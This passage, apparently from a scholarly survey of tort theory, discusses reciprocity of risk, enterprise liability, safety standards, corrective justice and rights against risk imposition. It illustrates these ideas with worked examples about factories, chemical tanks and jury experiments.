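She also argues that if physical laws determine everything, each event is either certain or impossible, so a risk only reflects what somebody knows. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, and she sees no moral reason to judge an injurer from a standpoint that was neither his nor the victim's. That objection applies equally to the probability in the Hand formula, so it gives no reason to prefer the cost-benefit test. Her point about descriptions is a stronger objection to Fletcher, because a court applying the cost-benefit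 test can add up expected losses without sorting them into kinds.

Whether a risk runs only one way can also depend on the period considered. Fletcher mentions a motorist who hits a pedestrian walking to his own parked car. At the moment of the accident only the driver endangers the other, but ten minutes later the pedestrian would have been driving too. The legal philosopher Charles Fried treats risks taken at different times as offsetting. Over a lifetime, that makes motorists roughly equal to most pedestrians, but not to those who never drive. The period makes no difference for the glue company's neighbours, who will never release toxic fumes. Reciprocity is therefore easier to apply to a factory than to a road.

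### A tax on risk

Hurd calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship but argues that its thesis doesn't work. She reads it as a theory of unjust enrichment, which requires people to give up what they have unfairly gained at others' expense. An airline gains nothing when its plane falls on a house, just as the glue company gains nothing when its fumes escape. On that reading, the airline's gain must come from flying, which exposes people below to a danger they do not impose in return.

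But the airline gains from imposing the risk whether or not a plane crashes. The gain begins with the risky activity and usually ends when the harm occurs, since the airline loses its plane. If the wrong is the unequal risk, Hurd argues, people should pay for every such risk they impose. She would expect a theory like Fletcher's to replace accident law with a fund that charges people for the extra risk they create and pays those at risk.

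The glue company would pay each of its hundred neighbours 0.1 units a year, the expected harm. In ten years it would pay 100 units, equal to the harm from one release. A household that fell ill would have received 1 unit by then and lost 100. Hurd does not recommend this scheme. She thinks it would be impossible to administer, because officials would have to weigh one neighbour's pit bull against the other's tractor, pond and boomerang. She also thinks that an unknown risk that never leads to harm, such as walking under a safe that doesn't fall, leaves a person no worse off, so there is nothing to compensate.

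Nor does she see why Fletcher allows excuses. Someone who takes your umbrella by an honest mistake still has to give it back.

Fletcher has a better answer to the first of these objections than she allows. He bases the victim's claim on equal security, not on the injurer's gain, and he calls compensation a substitute for security. A right to full payment after an accident is worth something to every exposed household before any accident, much as an insurance policy is. So a rule that pays only the injured household can still benefit all hundred. This answer works less well for illness or death, which money does not undo. It also fits poorly with excuses, since a household whose injurer is excused loses its cover unless the government provides it.

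### Who benefits and who could have avoided it

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers fairness, standing and causation as moral bases for Fletcher's principle and finds none compelling. He then argues from cases that two other considerations override reciprocity, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are spread.

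Suppose a quarry firm sounds a siren before each blast, and a walker hears it and climbs the fence to watch. The walker does not endanger the firm, so the risk runs only one way, but few people would make the firm pay in full for his injuries. Fletcher himself notes that when a victim's carelessness endangers only the victim, the reason for denying compensation has nothing to do with reciprocity. That reason hardly applies to the glue company's neighbours, who could avoid the fumes only by moving house.

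Suppose that a reservoir above a village supplies the village's water and bursts even though its owner took every care. The risk is the same as if the owner had built it for private fishing, but making the owner pay seems less clearly fair when the victims all drink the water. The Third Restatement has a similar rule, under which strict liability does not protect people who approach a danger to gain something from it. If an escaped zoo animal injures someone living nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but an injured visitor has to prove negligence.

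Benefits are as hard to classify as risks. Simons notes that blasting may lower the cost of buildings for everybody, whereas a dog is company mainly for its owner's household. If strict liability depended on whether an activity's benefits are unshared, the case for it would be stronger for dogs than for blasting, roughly the reverse of the traditional rules. He adds that an activity can be very valuable even if it benefits only a few people, so asking who benefits does not reintroduce the cost-benefit test.

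A shared benefit offsets very little of the loss to the few who are hurt, as with the road that the glue company might pay for. The benefit may serve better as a reason to make everyone who drinks the water help cover that loss.

### Bicycles, trucks and a chemical spill

Sanders and colleagues, who tested the effects of carelessness and location in their glue-maker experiment, also tested reciprocity. They told participants about a Mr Blair, whose tyre bursts on a spike hidden under leaves. He runs into a cyclist, who is left with a $15,000 medical bill. No rider or driver could have avoided the accident. In different versions, Blair is riding a bicycle or driving a pickup truck, and is either working or on his own time.

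In a first version, 198 people read both the bicycle and the truck story, and 58% would have made the truck driver pay all or part of the bill, compared with 45% for the cyclist. In a second sample, 256 people each read only one story, and the gap was wider, at 63% for the truck driver and 42% for the cyclist. So reciprocity mattered, as Fletcher would expect. People were also more willing to hold Blair liable when Blair was working for a business, though in the second sample this difference could have been due to chance.

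Many participants would have imposed liability more widely than Fletcher. Even when two private cyclists collided, 39% in each sample would have made Blair pay something. Most of those who held him liable in any of the stories said he should pay because he caused the accident, although he had not been careless.

In the last experiment, 235 people recruited online each read one of four stories. In the new story, a railway's tank car leaked a toxic chemical through a faulty valve. Staff had inspected the valve that day and could not have found the defect. A man working in his cellar did not hear the police telling people to leave, and he breathed the fumes. Half the participants imagined themselves as jurors and learned that American courts hold people liable in such cases only for negligence.

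| Who caused the accident | Would make them pay, no instruction | Would make them pay, told of the negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Private cyclist** | 46% | 7% |
| **Private truck driver** | 58% | 13% |
| **Company truck driver** | 43% | 17% |
| **Railway with a chemical leak** | 83% | 44% |

The instruction almost removed liability between cyclists, but nearly half the participants still held the railway liable. Some of them suspected a fault that the story had ruled out. Without the instruction, 55% thought the railway was not entirely innocent. Among participants who thought the defendant was entirely innocent, 62% made the railway pay and 59% made the private truck driver pay. That difference is small, and the railway figure comes from only about thirteen people. With the instruction, the gap in this group was larger, as 30% made the railway pay and 15% or less made the other defendants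 pay.

The chemical story also differed from the others in that the danger was unusual as well as one-sided and the railway was a large company. The results therefore support the law's special treatment of certain activities better than they support reciprocity as the reason for it.

Participants often wanted to divide the loss. Of those who read about the two cyclists without the instruction, 11% would have made Blair pay the whole bill and 36% part of it. The average award was 26% of the bill, compared with 71% for the chemical leak. Spafford, who would split the loss between a blameless injurer and the victim, would probably approve. American courts divide losses between people who were both at fault but have no rule for dividing them when nobody was at fault.

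## Fair shares of burden and benefit

Two careful drivers endanger each other equally, so if they collide, Fletcher would leave the loss with whichever of them suffers it. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, objects that this rule distributes the risk fairly but not the harm. Living with a small risk rarely changes anyone's life, while losing a leg usually does. Keating accepts Fletcher's rule where a single injurer would have to bear the whole loss. But a company can often take a loss that could wreck one victim's life and spread it over everyone who gains from what the company does, so that each carries a small burden. Under enterprise liability, a form of strict liability, a business pays for the accidents characteristic of its activities, however careful it was.

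### A sailor and a drydock

A little after midnight on 14 March 1963, a seaman called Lane came back drunk from shore leave to a US Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. On his way along the dock wall he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, for no known reason. The wheels controlled the flooding of tanks on one side of the dock. The ship slid off its blocks and hit the wall, and parts of the dock sank. The dock's owner, Bushey, sued the government as Lane's employer.

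The trial judge found for Bushey on the ground that making employers pay leads to a better use of resources. On appeal in 1968, Judge Henry Friendly agreed that the government should pay but rejected that reason. He thought liability was unlikely to change how the Coast Guard screened its sailors. Leaving the loss with the drydock might have done more good, because it could have led dock owners to put locks on their valves, as most modern docks already had. He also did not think it was enough that the government could easily afford the damage. He relied instead on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities. The Coast Guard could expect drunken sailors to do some damage on the way back to their ship, even if nobody could have predicted that one would turn the drydock's wheels. Friendly added that the government would not have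 been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

That boundary matters to Keating because the legal historian George Priest had argued that enterprise liability has no natural stopping point. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, limits enterprise liability to risks that an activity raises above their ordinary level in daily life and that remain after reasonable care. In one case, a child began playing with fire after winning a toy lighter from a gumball machine. Matches, candles or a stove could have had the same effect, so Keating sees no reason to attribute the accident to gumball machines.

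Bushey had agreed to let the crew come and go, and could have charged for the danger. But Friendly's principle did not depend on that agreement, and it seems stronger where the victims had no such chance to charge.

### Why those who gain should pay

Keating asks, in the tradition of Rawls, what rules free and equal people would agree on for the accidents that useful activities cause, if they wanted to cooperate on fair terms. Rawls applied this approach to a society's main institutions, and Keating extends it to accident law. Everyone has an interest in liberty, because nobody can do much without endangering others a little. Everyone also has an interest in security, because injury or early death can end any plans. The fair rules are those that give each person the best conditions for pursuing their own aims over a whole life.

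Keating's test for unequal risks resembles Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst off. Petrol tankers sometimes explode, and few people will ever use the right to run one. But Manhattan residents who never drive still depend on taxis and deliveries, so they are better off with the tankers than without them. They are better off still if the tanker companies pay for the damage from explosions. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so Keating considers potential victims as a class, and he thinks strict liability gives them the best terms.

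The argument also depends on a change in the kind of accidents that tort law deals with. In 1897 Holmes observed that tort law had developed around isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, but that courts now dealt mainly with injuries from railways, factories and similar businesses, which the public sooner or later paid for through prices. Keating accordingly contrasts a "world of acts", in which accidents strike at random, with a "world of activities", in which large organisations can predict them.

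Suppose a thousand companies each keep a chemical tank with an alarm, and each tank has a 0.5% chance a year of a leak that does $10 million of harm. About five tanks will leak in an ordinary year. If the companies insure against liability, each pays about $50,000 a year, which a company with 100,000 customers can recover by charging each one 50 cents a year. If the companies owe nothing, the people near the five leaking tanks bear $50 million of harm, and none of them could have known that the tank near them would leak that year.

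A company does nothing wrong by leaving out a containment wall that costs more than the harm it would prevent, but it acts unreasonably if it then refuses to pay for leaks. Keating and Papayannis disagree about this conditional wrong. Keating's favourite illustration is *Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964), in which a city left its water mains in the ground until they burst. He thinks this practice may well have been reasonable, because regular inspection would have meant digging up the streets. But the practice also kept down the cost of water, and the court held that the city should pay for the damage and spread the cost among the customers who had saved money.

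Keating's argument is about fairness because he cares who shares a loss, whereas an economist who wants to spread losses cares only that enough people share them. He acknowledges the odd consequence that what a company owes depends partly on the state of the insurance market. Where nobody can insure against an activity's accidents, strict liability only moves a ruinous loss from one person to another, so he compares risks instead, as Fletcher does. The argument therefore gives little guidance on uninsurable harm, including the worst harms that people fear from AI.

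### More care than the cost-benefit test requires

Enterprise liability makes a careful company pay for injuries without requiring it to be more careful. When the injuries are grave, Keating thinks the company should be more careful too. *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (Keating, 2003) adapts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Transmitting equipment has crushed a television technician while a billion people are watching *Baywatch*, and rescuers can save the technician's life only by interrupting the programme for half an hour. If each viewer would pay two cents to avoid the interruption, the total is $20 million, about twice the value American regulators put on a life, so under the cost-benefit test the episode should continue.

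Keating replies that no number of disappointed viewers can justify the death, because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable to a life. The number of people affected would matter if the burdens were comparable, for example if some people risked death and others paralysis. Likewise, he argues, a significant risk of grave injury to some people is fair only if removing it would impose a comparable burden on others. He exempts small enough risks, because a ban on imposing any risk of death would rule out most ordinary activities. This exemption is sensible, but it makes people's protection depend heavily on where regulators draw the line between small and significant risks.

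Keating thinks two standards in American safety law fit this reasoning. The safe standard requires regulators to eliminate every significant risk of grave injury, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra margin for infants and children. The feasible standard requires regulators to reduce significant risks as far as they can without crippling the activity. It governs toxic hazards at work under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (2003), Keating uses the example of cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease. In 1981 the Supreme Court cited an estimate that some 35,000 working and retired cotton workers had the most disabling form of the disease.

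The tank example can illustrate how far these standards differ from the Hand formula. Suppose ten people live within reach of a leak, which would kill one of them, a loss valued at $10 million. The tank earns $200,000 a year before any spending on safety, which is typical of the industry. The alarm and the wall have the same costs and effects as before, and for another $250,000 a year the company could put the tank in an underground vault. Regulators call a risk significant if it exceeds one in a million a year for any one person.

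| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a death | Risk to each neighbour | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 |
| **Alarm** | $40,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 | $160,000 |
| **Alarm and wall** | $100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Alarm, wall and vault** | $350,000 | 0.001% | 1 in a million | −$150,000 |

The Hand formula still requires only the alarm. The feasible standard requires the wall as well, because the company can pay for it and stay in business. The safe standard requires the vault, which the company can't afford, so it closes the tank.

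For Keating, the right standard depends on what people would have to give up. A country with plenty of food loses little if its farms become slightly less productive, so he supports the safe standard for pesticides. Giving up cotton or petroleum would be a burden comparable to grave injury, at least in a society that depends on them, so the feasible standard suits those industries. By the same reasoning, a tank of chemicals for garden swimming pools would have to meet the safe standard, while a tank that supplied a waterworks would only have to meet the feasible one.

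Critics call both standards irrational. Keating's *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* quotes the legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who argue that feasibility analysis fits neither a theory of well-being nor a theory of duties. On the figures above, the wall costs $15 million for each death it prevents. If spending elsewhere saves a life for $10 million, the same money could save three people for every two the wall saves. Closing the tank is even harder to defend, because it gives up $100,000 of profit a year to remove a 0.1% chance of a death, which comes to $100 million per life saved.

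Keating answers that avoiding waste is one value among several. A grave injury takes away abilities that people need for almost any goal, while a little more money seldom adds anything comparable. Also, if the company left out the wall, its owners and customers would keep the $60,000 rather than spend it on saving lives elsewhere. The critics' comparison is therefore stronger against a government with a fixed safety budget than against a company that wants to spend less on protecting its neighbours.

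The feasible standard has a different weakness, because the protection it requires depends on profits. If tanks like this one earned only $90,000 before safety costs, the wall would put them out of business, and the neighbours would get only the alarm. Keating concedes that success in the market can be a poor measure of an activity's value. Under apartheid, Black South Africans took extremely dangerous jobs in diamond mines because their alternatives were worse, so the mines' survival did not make the danger fair. The standard can even be laxer than full cost-benefit analysis, since it would let a company keep a tank whose expected harm exceeds its profit.

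### What payment cannot repair

When money can replace what a victim has lost, as it could in *Vincent*, Keating accepts that companies that pay for every injury need not take extra care as well. But money cannot compensate someone who has been killed, so the terms on which people face a risk of death have to be fair before anyone is harmed.

At common law, a claim for personal injury ended when the victim died. Lord Campbell's Act of 1846 gave English dependants a claim for the money that the dead person would probably have provided, and American states copied it. In most of those states, nobody can still recover what the life was worth to the person who lost it. One result is the lawyers' saying that it is cheaper to kill a victim than to maim one. Keating cites figures for New York City showing that the average jury award between 1984 and 1993 was a little over $1 million for a death and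 more than $3 million in comparable injury cases. Companies therefore have less financial reason to prevent deaths than serious injuries, even though people have more reason to fear death.

Other legal remedies help only in part. Courts reserve punitive damages mainly for serious wrongdoing, but a driver who looks away from the road for a second can also kill someone. A judge can order a mine to close but cannot order it to have no accidents. Keating concludes that regulators must set precautions directly, before anyone is hurt.

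This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that regulators should go beyond the cost-benefit test. A regulator could correct the weak incentive that tort law gives by valuing each life at $10 million and requiring the alarm but not the wall. To require the wall, the regulator also has to accept Keating's claim that a neighbour's life and the company's savings are not comparable.

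### Should only wrongdoers pay?

Many philosophers of tort law think Keating misunderstands the purpose of a lawsuit, which they see as corrective justice. In Jules Coleman's version, which Keating takes as typical, the particular person whose action caused someone else a wrongful loss has a duty to repair it. These philosophers argue that if the company took all reasonable care, there is no wrong to correct. On this view, a blameless accident is bad luck for the villager, like a flood, and no reason to make someone else pay.

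Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, adds that the ability to spread losses has nothing to do with what one party did to the other. An insurance company a thousand miles away could spread the villager's loss just as well, and a villager struck by lightning needs help just as much. If loss spreading is the reason for payment, it is hard to see why tank victims should be paid and lightning victims should not, or why the tank's owner should be the one to pay. Weinrib thinks judges who rely on such reasons mistake a dispute between two people for a question about how society should distribute its resources.

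Keating replies that the company pays because it chose to endanger its neighbours for its own advantage, not merely because it is good at spreading losses. The same is not true of the distant insurer or the lightning. He accepts that this is a principle of distribution, and argues that tort law rests on such principles even when it corrects wrongs, because people need to know what they owe each other before they can say who has fallen short. A follower of Weinrib might still ask why a court that cares about distribution should consider only the gains and losses from one activity. Under Keating's principle, a struggling cooperative that owns the tank must pay even if the injured neighbour is a millionaire.

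Coleman leaves more room for agreement. On Keating's reading, Coleman and the philosopher Arthur Ripstein treat the failure to repair some harms as a wrong, so a careful company might owe payment under corrective justice too. Some people who reject Rawls's views on redistribution also support the principle. Nozick, a libertarian, thought it fairest for airports, airlines and ultimately their passengers to bear the costs of airport noise.

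Corrective justice theorists also object that without the idea of fault, it is often impossible to say whose activity caused an accident. Baron Bramwell, one of the English judges in *Rylands*, observed in 1865 that when two carriages collide and neither driver is negligent, the collision is as much the act of one as of the other. Keating accepts this for many road accidents and would use negligence or no-fault insurance there. The objection has little force in the case of the tank, since the chemical came from the company's land and hurt people in their homes.

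### Social insurance and shared benefits

Even people who want to spread accident losses may think courts are a bad way to do it. If lawyers and courts use up a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, compensating the $50 million of harm that the thousand tanks cause each year costs $100 million. A public insurance scheme would probably do it for much less, and could also compensate lightning victims.

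Keating answers that the right people have to fund the insurance. If villagers insure themselves against leaks, the premiums spread the loss among potential victims and the tank's owners contribute nothing. A scheme funded by general taxation spreads it among people who may have no connection with the tank. But the government could charge the owners $50,000 a year for each tank and pay victims from the proceeds, without any lawsuits. Keating has no reason to object to this. He points out that enterprise liability first appeared in the workers' compensation laws of the early twentieth century, which replaced lawsuits by injured employees. The objection is a strong argument against using courts, but it doesn't undermine his principle about who should pay.

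Fairness is harder to judge when the victims benefit too. The people whose property Iowa City flooded presumably drank its water and paid its low charges. Perhaps everyone who benefits in this way would accept a rule that kept prices down but left a few unlucky people to bear the losses.

Keating replies that a shared benefit is a reason for sharing the loss. Enterprise liability does this fairly well when the benefit comes through a purchase. A villager who buys the company's products pays the same 50 cents towards leaks as other customers, and receives full compensation if the local tank leaks. It works badly when people benefit without paying. On Keating's principle, the downstream towns whose river the tank cleaned should share the loss, but a court can charge only the company. So fairness, as well as efficiency, supports making the towns pay towards the clean water.

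### Security first, then efficiency

Geistfeld (2003), in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, observes that tort law has traditionally ranked people's physical security above other people's freedom to act, while economists add up the costs to both and minimise the total. He argues that the right to physical security comes first and limits what courts may do to promote general welfare. Within that limit, courts need economics to work out how each rule would divide gains and losses between the people who hold the right and the people who must respect it.

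The original tank example, in which money can repair the harm, shows how this might work. With the alarm and no compensation, the total cost is $90,000 a year, of which the villagers bear $50,000. Someone who minimises costs would stop there. Someone who puts the villagers' security first must protect or compensate them, and looks for the cheapest way to do so. Without legal costs, installing the alarm and paying for leaks is cheaper than adding the wall, which would raise the total to $110,000. But if each dollar of compensation adds a dollar in legal costs, the alarm with full compensation costs $140,000, while the alarm and wall with full compensation cost only $120,000. The company should then build a wall that the Hand formula would not require, partly because the wall costs less than compensating the villagers for the leaks it prevents.

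Geistfeld also responds to Kaplow and Shavell's argument that any principle of fairness will sometimes make everyone worse off. In their village of identical tanks, every household both holds the right and owes the duty. A rule that makes every household richer and no less safe takes away nothing the right protects, so the right gives no reason to reject it. Geistfeld further argues that tort law can achieve the distribution such a right requires at lower cost than the tax system, although economists usually prefer to leave distribution to taxes.

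Weinrib calls a tort law that pursues both compensation and deterrence "a congeries of unharmonized and competing purposes". Geistfeld hopes to show that both protect the same right, since a company can respect its neighbours' security by preventing harm and by compensating for it. That works well for a damaged house, but a company can't compensate someone its leak has killed. It has to respect the right by taking greater care instead, and somebody has to decide how much. Giving security absolute priority would rule out driving, while setting the limit on care by adding up everyone's gains and losses would bring back the cost-benefit test.

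## Consent and the right not to be put at risk

One way to set that limit without adding up gains and losses is to let the people in danger decide. Suppose each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, and only that person can waive it. The glue company would then need consent from all hundred households before it made any glue, and one refusal would stop it. Neither its choice of filter nor a promise to pay for every illness would change that.

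A right not to be put at risk explains some judgments that a right against injury alone does not. Someone who puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. McCarthy's Risk Thesis is the claim that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. He accepts this claim but denies that others always need our consent to impose such risks, because a right that only its holder could waive would forbid far too much.

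### Why the right forbids almost everything

Most of what people do puts others at slight risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian, a plane might fall on a house, and someone making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone could veto the risks others impose on them, you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, since the smoke slightly endangers my health. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

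Sometimes even doing nothing would override someone's veto. Hansson imagines a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. If the only competent repairman goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so the cost-benefit test favors sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. But the people nearby also have rights, and they have not agreed to the risk from releasing the gas. The factory could ask the repairman to volunteer, but if he declined, a strict right against risk would forbid both options.

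In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick compares a person's rights to a line around him and asks whether others may cross it if they pay him. He considers three rules for acts that only might cross the line: forbid the act, allow it if the person who takes the risk pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers. He thought no one in the natural-rights tradition had found a principled way to choose among them.

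### A threshold for small risks

The simplest way to keep the right from forbidding ordinary activities is to limit it to risks above a certain size, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death. Driving past a pedestrian would then not infringe the right, but playing Russian roulette on someone with a six-chamber revolver would.

It is hard to justify any particular probability below which imposing a risk violates no one's rights. Nozick noted that the natural-rights tradition sets no minimum for harm, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a certain but trivial loss violates rights, there is no obvious way to decide which chances of a serious loss are too small to matter. Regulators do have thresholds, and according to Hansson the usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. But he regards these as risks that people have accepted,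 which doesn't show that they are acceptable.

A threshold also gives odd results when a risk falls on many people. McCarthy describes Smith, who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a risk of one in a million. If the threshold lies between those two risks, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while using the river infringes nobody's. Yet using the river would cause one death on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from using the pond.

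Small risks also add up for the victim. Someone who faces a thousand hazards a year, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing him, has a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. Every one of those hazards is below the threshold, so nobody has infringed his right, even though his total risk is the same as if he lived near the chemical tank with only the alarm installed. Nozick saw that a limit on the total would need some central body to decide which activities to allow, and rights alone do not determine how that body should choose.

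We also cannot always tell whether a risk is above the threshold. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives a fatal disease to five out of every thousand people exposed.

| Chemical | Disease | Rate without exposure | Rate with exposure | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A rare liver cancer | Almost 0% | 0.5% | Who the victims are |
| **B** | Leukaemia | 1.0% | 1.5% | That there are about five victims, but not which of the fifteen patients they are |
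| **C** | Lung cancer | 10.0% | 10.5% | Nothing, since chance could explain the difference |

As a rough rule, he writes, studies of human populations can reliably detect a risk only if it raises the rate of a disease by about a tenth. If a disease kills one person in ten, an added risk of 1 in 100 may go unnoticed, even though it is a thousand times the looser of the two usual limits and ten thousand times the stricter. A company could therefore infringe many people's rights without anyone, including the company, being able to show it.

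People care about more than the probability of harm. McCarthy compares two ways of spending Sunday morning. In one, he drives through the countryside for pleasure and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. In the other, he gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. The risk and the benefit are equal, but many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that the player's intentions may make the difference. If only risks above one in a hundred thousand infringed a right, neither morning would infringe any.

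Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to sort risks by what people would lose if they were forbidden or allowed. Some risks are so common in ordinary action that a general ban would take away too much freedom. Others would harm people's well-being too much if everyone were free to impose them, so each case needs a sufficient reason. This approach does not rely on a single number, and it treats the freedom to act as a right. Driving would probably fall in the first group and the glue factory in the second. The company would then have to show a sufficient reason for imposing the risk, and the cost-benefit test is one proposal for what counts as sufficient.

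### Crossing the right and paying for it

McCarthy accepts a right against every risk, however small, but allows people to infringe it for a good enough reason. The greater the risk, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. A tiny risk needs very little, so ordinary driving is permissible. Speeding normally isn't, though it may be when the driver is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent. McCarthy thinks a person with good enough reasons should still ask for consent first, unless asking would be too onerous. A driver can't find everyone she will pass, but the glue company could knock on a hundred doors. He thinks it should, though it may not have to stop if somebody says no.

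McCarthy's scale may be stricter than the cost-benefit test, since he thinks the benefit probably has to be much greater than the burden. The company's cheaper filter saves it 3 units a year and adds 2 units of expected harm, or 0.02 for each of the hundred households. The saving is 150 times one household's burden but only 1.5 times the burden on all of them, which may not be enough. McCarthy's river example suggests that he would add the households' claims together, and the company might then have to buy the better filter. But he offers no full theory of how rights add up, so his scale doesn't settle the case.

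Infringing a right normally creates a duty to compensate, which seems to bring back the paralysis, since nobody could pay every pedestrian she drives past. McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Under his Direct Payment Rule, which works like Hurd's fund, the glue company would pay every household each year for its risk. Under his Natural Lottery Rule, the company would owe nothing until somebody fell ill, and would then compensate that person's household in full. If the company is certain to pay, each household's prospects are as good under either rule as they would have been without the risk.

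The second rule, the Natural Lottery Rule, is much easier to follow. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, direct payment would mean ten thousand times as many transactions in the long run. The Natural Lottery Rule also means nobody has to estimate the probability, because the promise of full payment covers the exposed person whatever the odds are. If McCarthy is right, strict liability is justified as the cheapest way to pay for the risk, even if the careful company did nothing wrong.

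This argument holds only if the promise of compensation can be kept. A company with $2 million that could do $10 million of harm gives its neighbours much less than full cover, and a driver with no savings or insurance gives pedestrians almost none. Forbidding people to impose risks they can't cover would take away poor people's freedom to do many ordinary things, but allowing it would leave the people they endanger uncompensated. Nozick saw the same dilemma in the case of an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. He thought others may forbid the man to drive, but those who become safer must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. He thought they would owe nothing to a manufacturer who had to give up an unusually dangerous process but could make a profit in other ways.

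Hansson's chemicals raise a separate problem for the Natural Lottery Rule. McCarthy thinks the rule has the advantage of requiring us to know only who hurt whom, and with chemical A we can know that. With chemical B, fifteen people have leukaemia and the company caused five of the cases, but nobody can tell which five, so it can't pay only the people it harmed. It could pay all fifteen patients a third of their losses, which would be closer to direct payment. With chemical C, nobody would know that the company owed anything.

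Death is a problem for either rule, since a promise to pay someone after he has died is worth little to him. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to the payment while they were alive. In the version of the tank case where each of ten neighbours has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, a right to $10 million on death would be worth at most $5,000 a year, and a neighbour could sell it to an investor and spend the money. He would then receive money for bearing the risk, before any harm occurred. Nozick admitted that this would not fully compensate anyone who died.

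In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. One advantage of her principle is that people can apply it without knowing an exact probability. It also seems well suited to uninsurable harm, which no promise of payment can cover. But almost any car can kill someone, so a version that covered every irreparable harm at any probability would forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

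Perry and Ripstein have objected that liability for risk conflicts with central features of negligence law. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against this objection and consider it a promising account of the moral basis of liability. Even if they are right, the theory works best where the injurer can pay and the victim can prove who caused the loss.

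### Risks that come to nothing

Most households near the glue factory will never fall ill. On McCarthy's view, the company still infringes their rights every year, though its promise to pay makes up for it. Hurd would answer that the risk leaves them no worse off if they don't know about it and it never injures them, but philosophers disagree about this.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines that Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Several plausible accounts imply that Beth wrongs Adam, but whether she also harms him is a further question. The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a harm, distinct from the harm of the outcome.

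Perry denies this, and like Hurd he assumes a world in which physical laws determine every outcome in advance. In an example that Steigleder summarises, an airborne toxin makes about 25% of exposed workers seriously ill, because a quarter of them have a bodily trait that lets it take effect. The figure describes the group and makes no difference to what happens to any one worker. Perry still thinks that exposing people to risk can infringe their rights, because their strong interest in not being harmed gives them a further interest in others not putting them at risk of harm.

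John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, holds that a risk reduces a person's freedom by closing off options that would otherwise have been safe. A hidden trap on a path takes a safe option away from a walker even if she happens to step over it. Rowe criticises this account, and Adam's near miss seems to count against it, since he walked where he meant to walk and lost no option he would have noticed. Oberdiek could answer that the pavement was no longer safe, even if Adam didn't know it. But then the lost option is hard to distinguish from the risk itself, and anyone who doubts that the risk was a harm will also doubt that losing the option was.

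Oberdiek also has to say how large a risk is, because the same person belongs to many groups with different rates of injury. He would use the description under which the risk is gravest, so a West Virginia coal miner's risk is that of working in the mine, not the lower risk of living in coal country. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell asks whether that means using the still higher risk of a miner who is inattentive or already ill. The reviewer also doubts that we can always separate those who impose risks from those who bear them, since a driver does both. That doubt is weaker in the case of a factory and its neighbours.

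It seems possible to accept that Beth wronged Adam without deciding whether she harmed him. She had no good reason to endanger him, and her luck doesn't change that. But wronging him may not mean she owes him money. Adam has no medical bills, and most people would think a fine or a driving ban better than making her pay him.

### The owner's price and the court's

In 1972 Calabresi and the lawyer Douglas Melamed named two ways of protecting what the law says is yours. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it from you at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without asking, as long as they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. Strict liability for careful companies is a liability rule, so it protects the neighbours' claim to payment but not their power to refuse.

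The containment wall would cost the company $60,000 a year and prevent $40,000 of expected harm. Under a property rule, the company would have to buy the villagers' permission to operate without the wall, and it would pay up to $60,000 for that permission. Under a liability rule, it would operate without the wall and pay damages averaging $40,000.

| The least the villagers would accept | Property rule | Liability rule |
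|---|---|---|
| **$45,000** | No wall; the villagers receive between $45,000 and $60,000 | No wall; the villagers receive $40,000 |
| **$75,000** | The company builds the wall | No wall; the villagers receive $40,000 |

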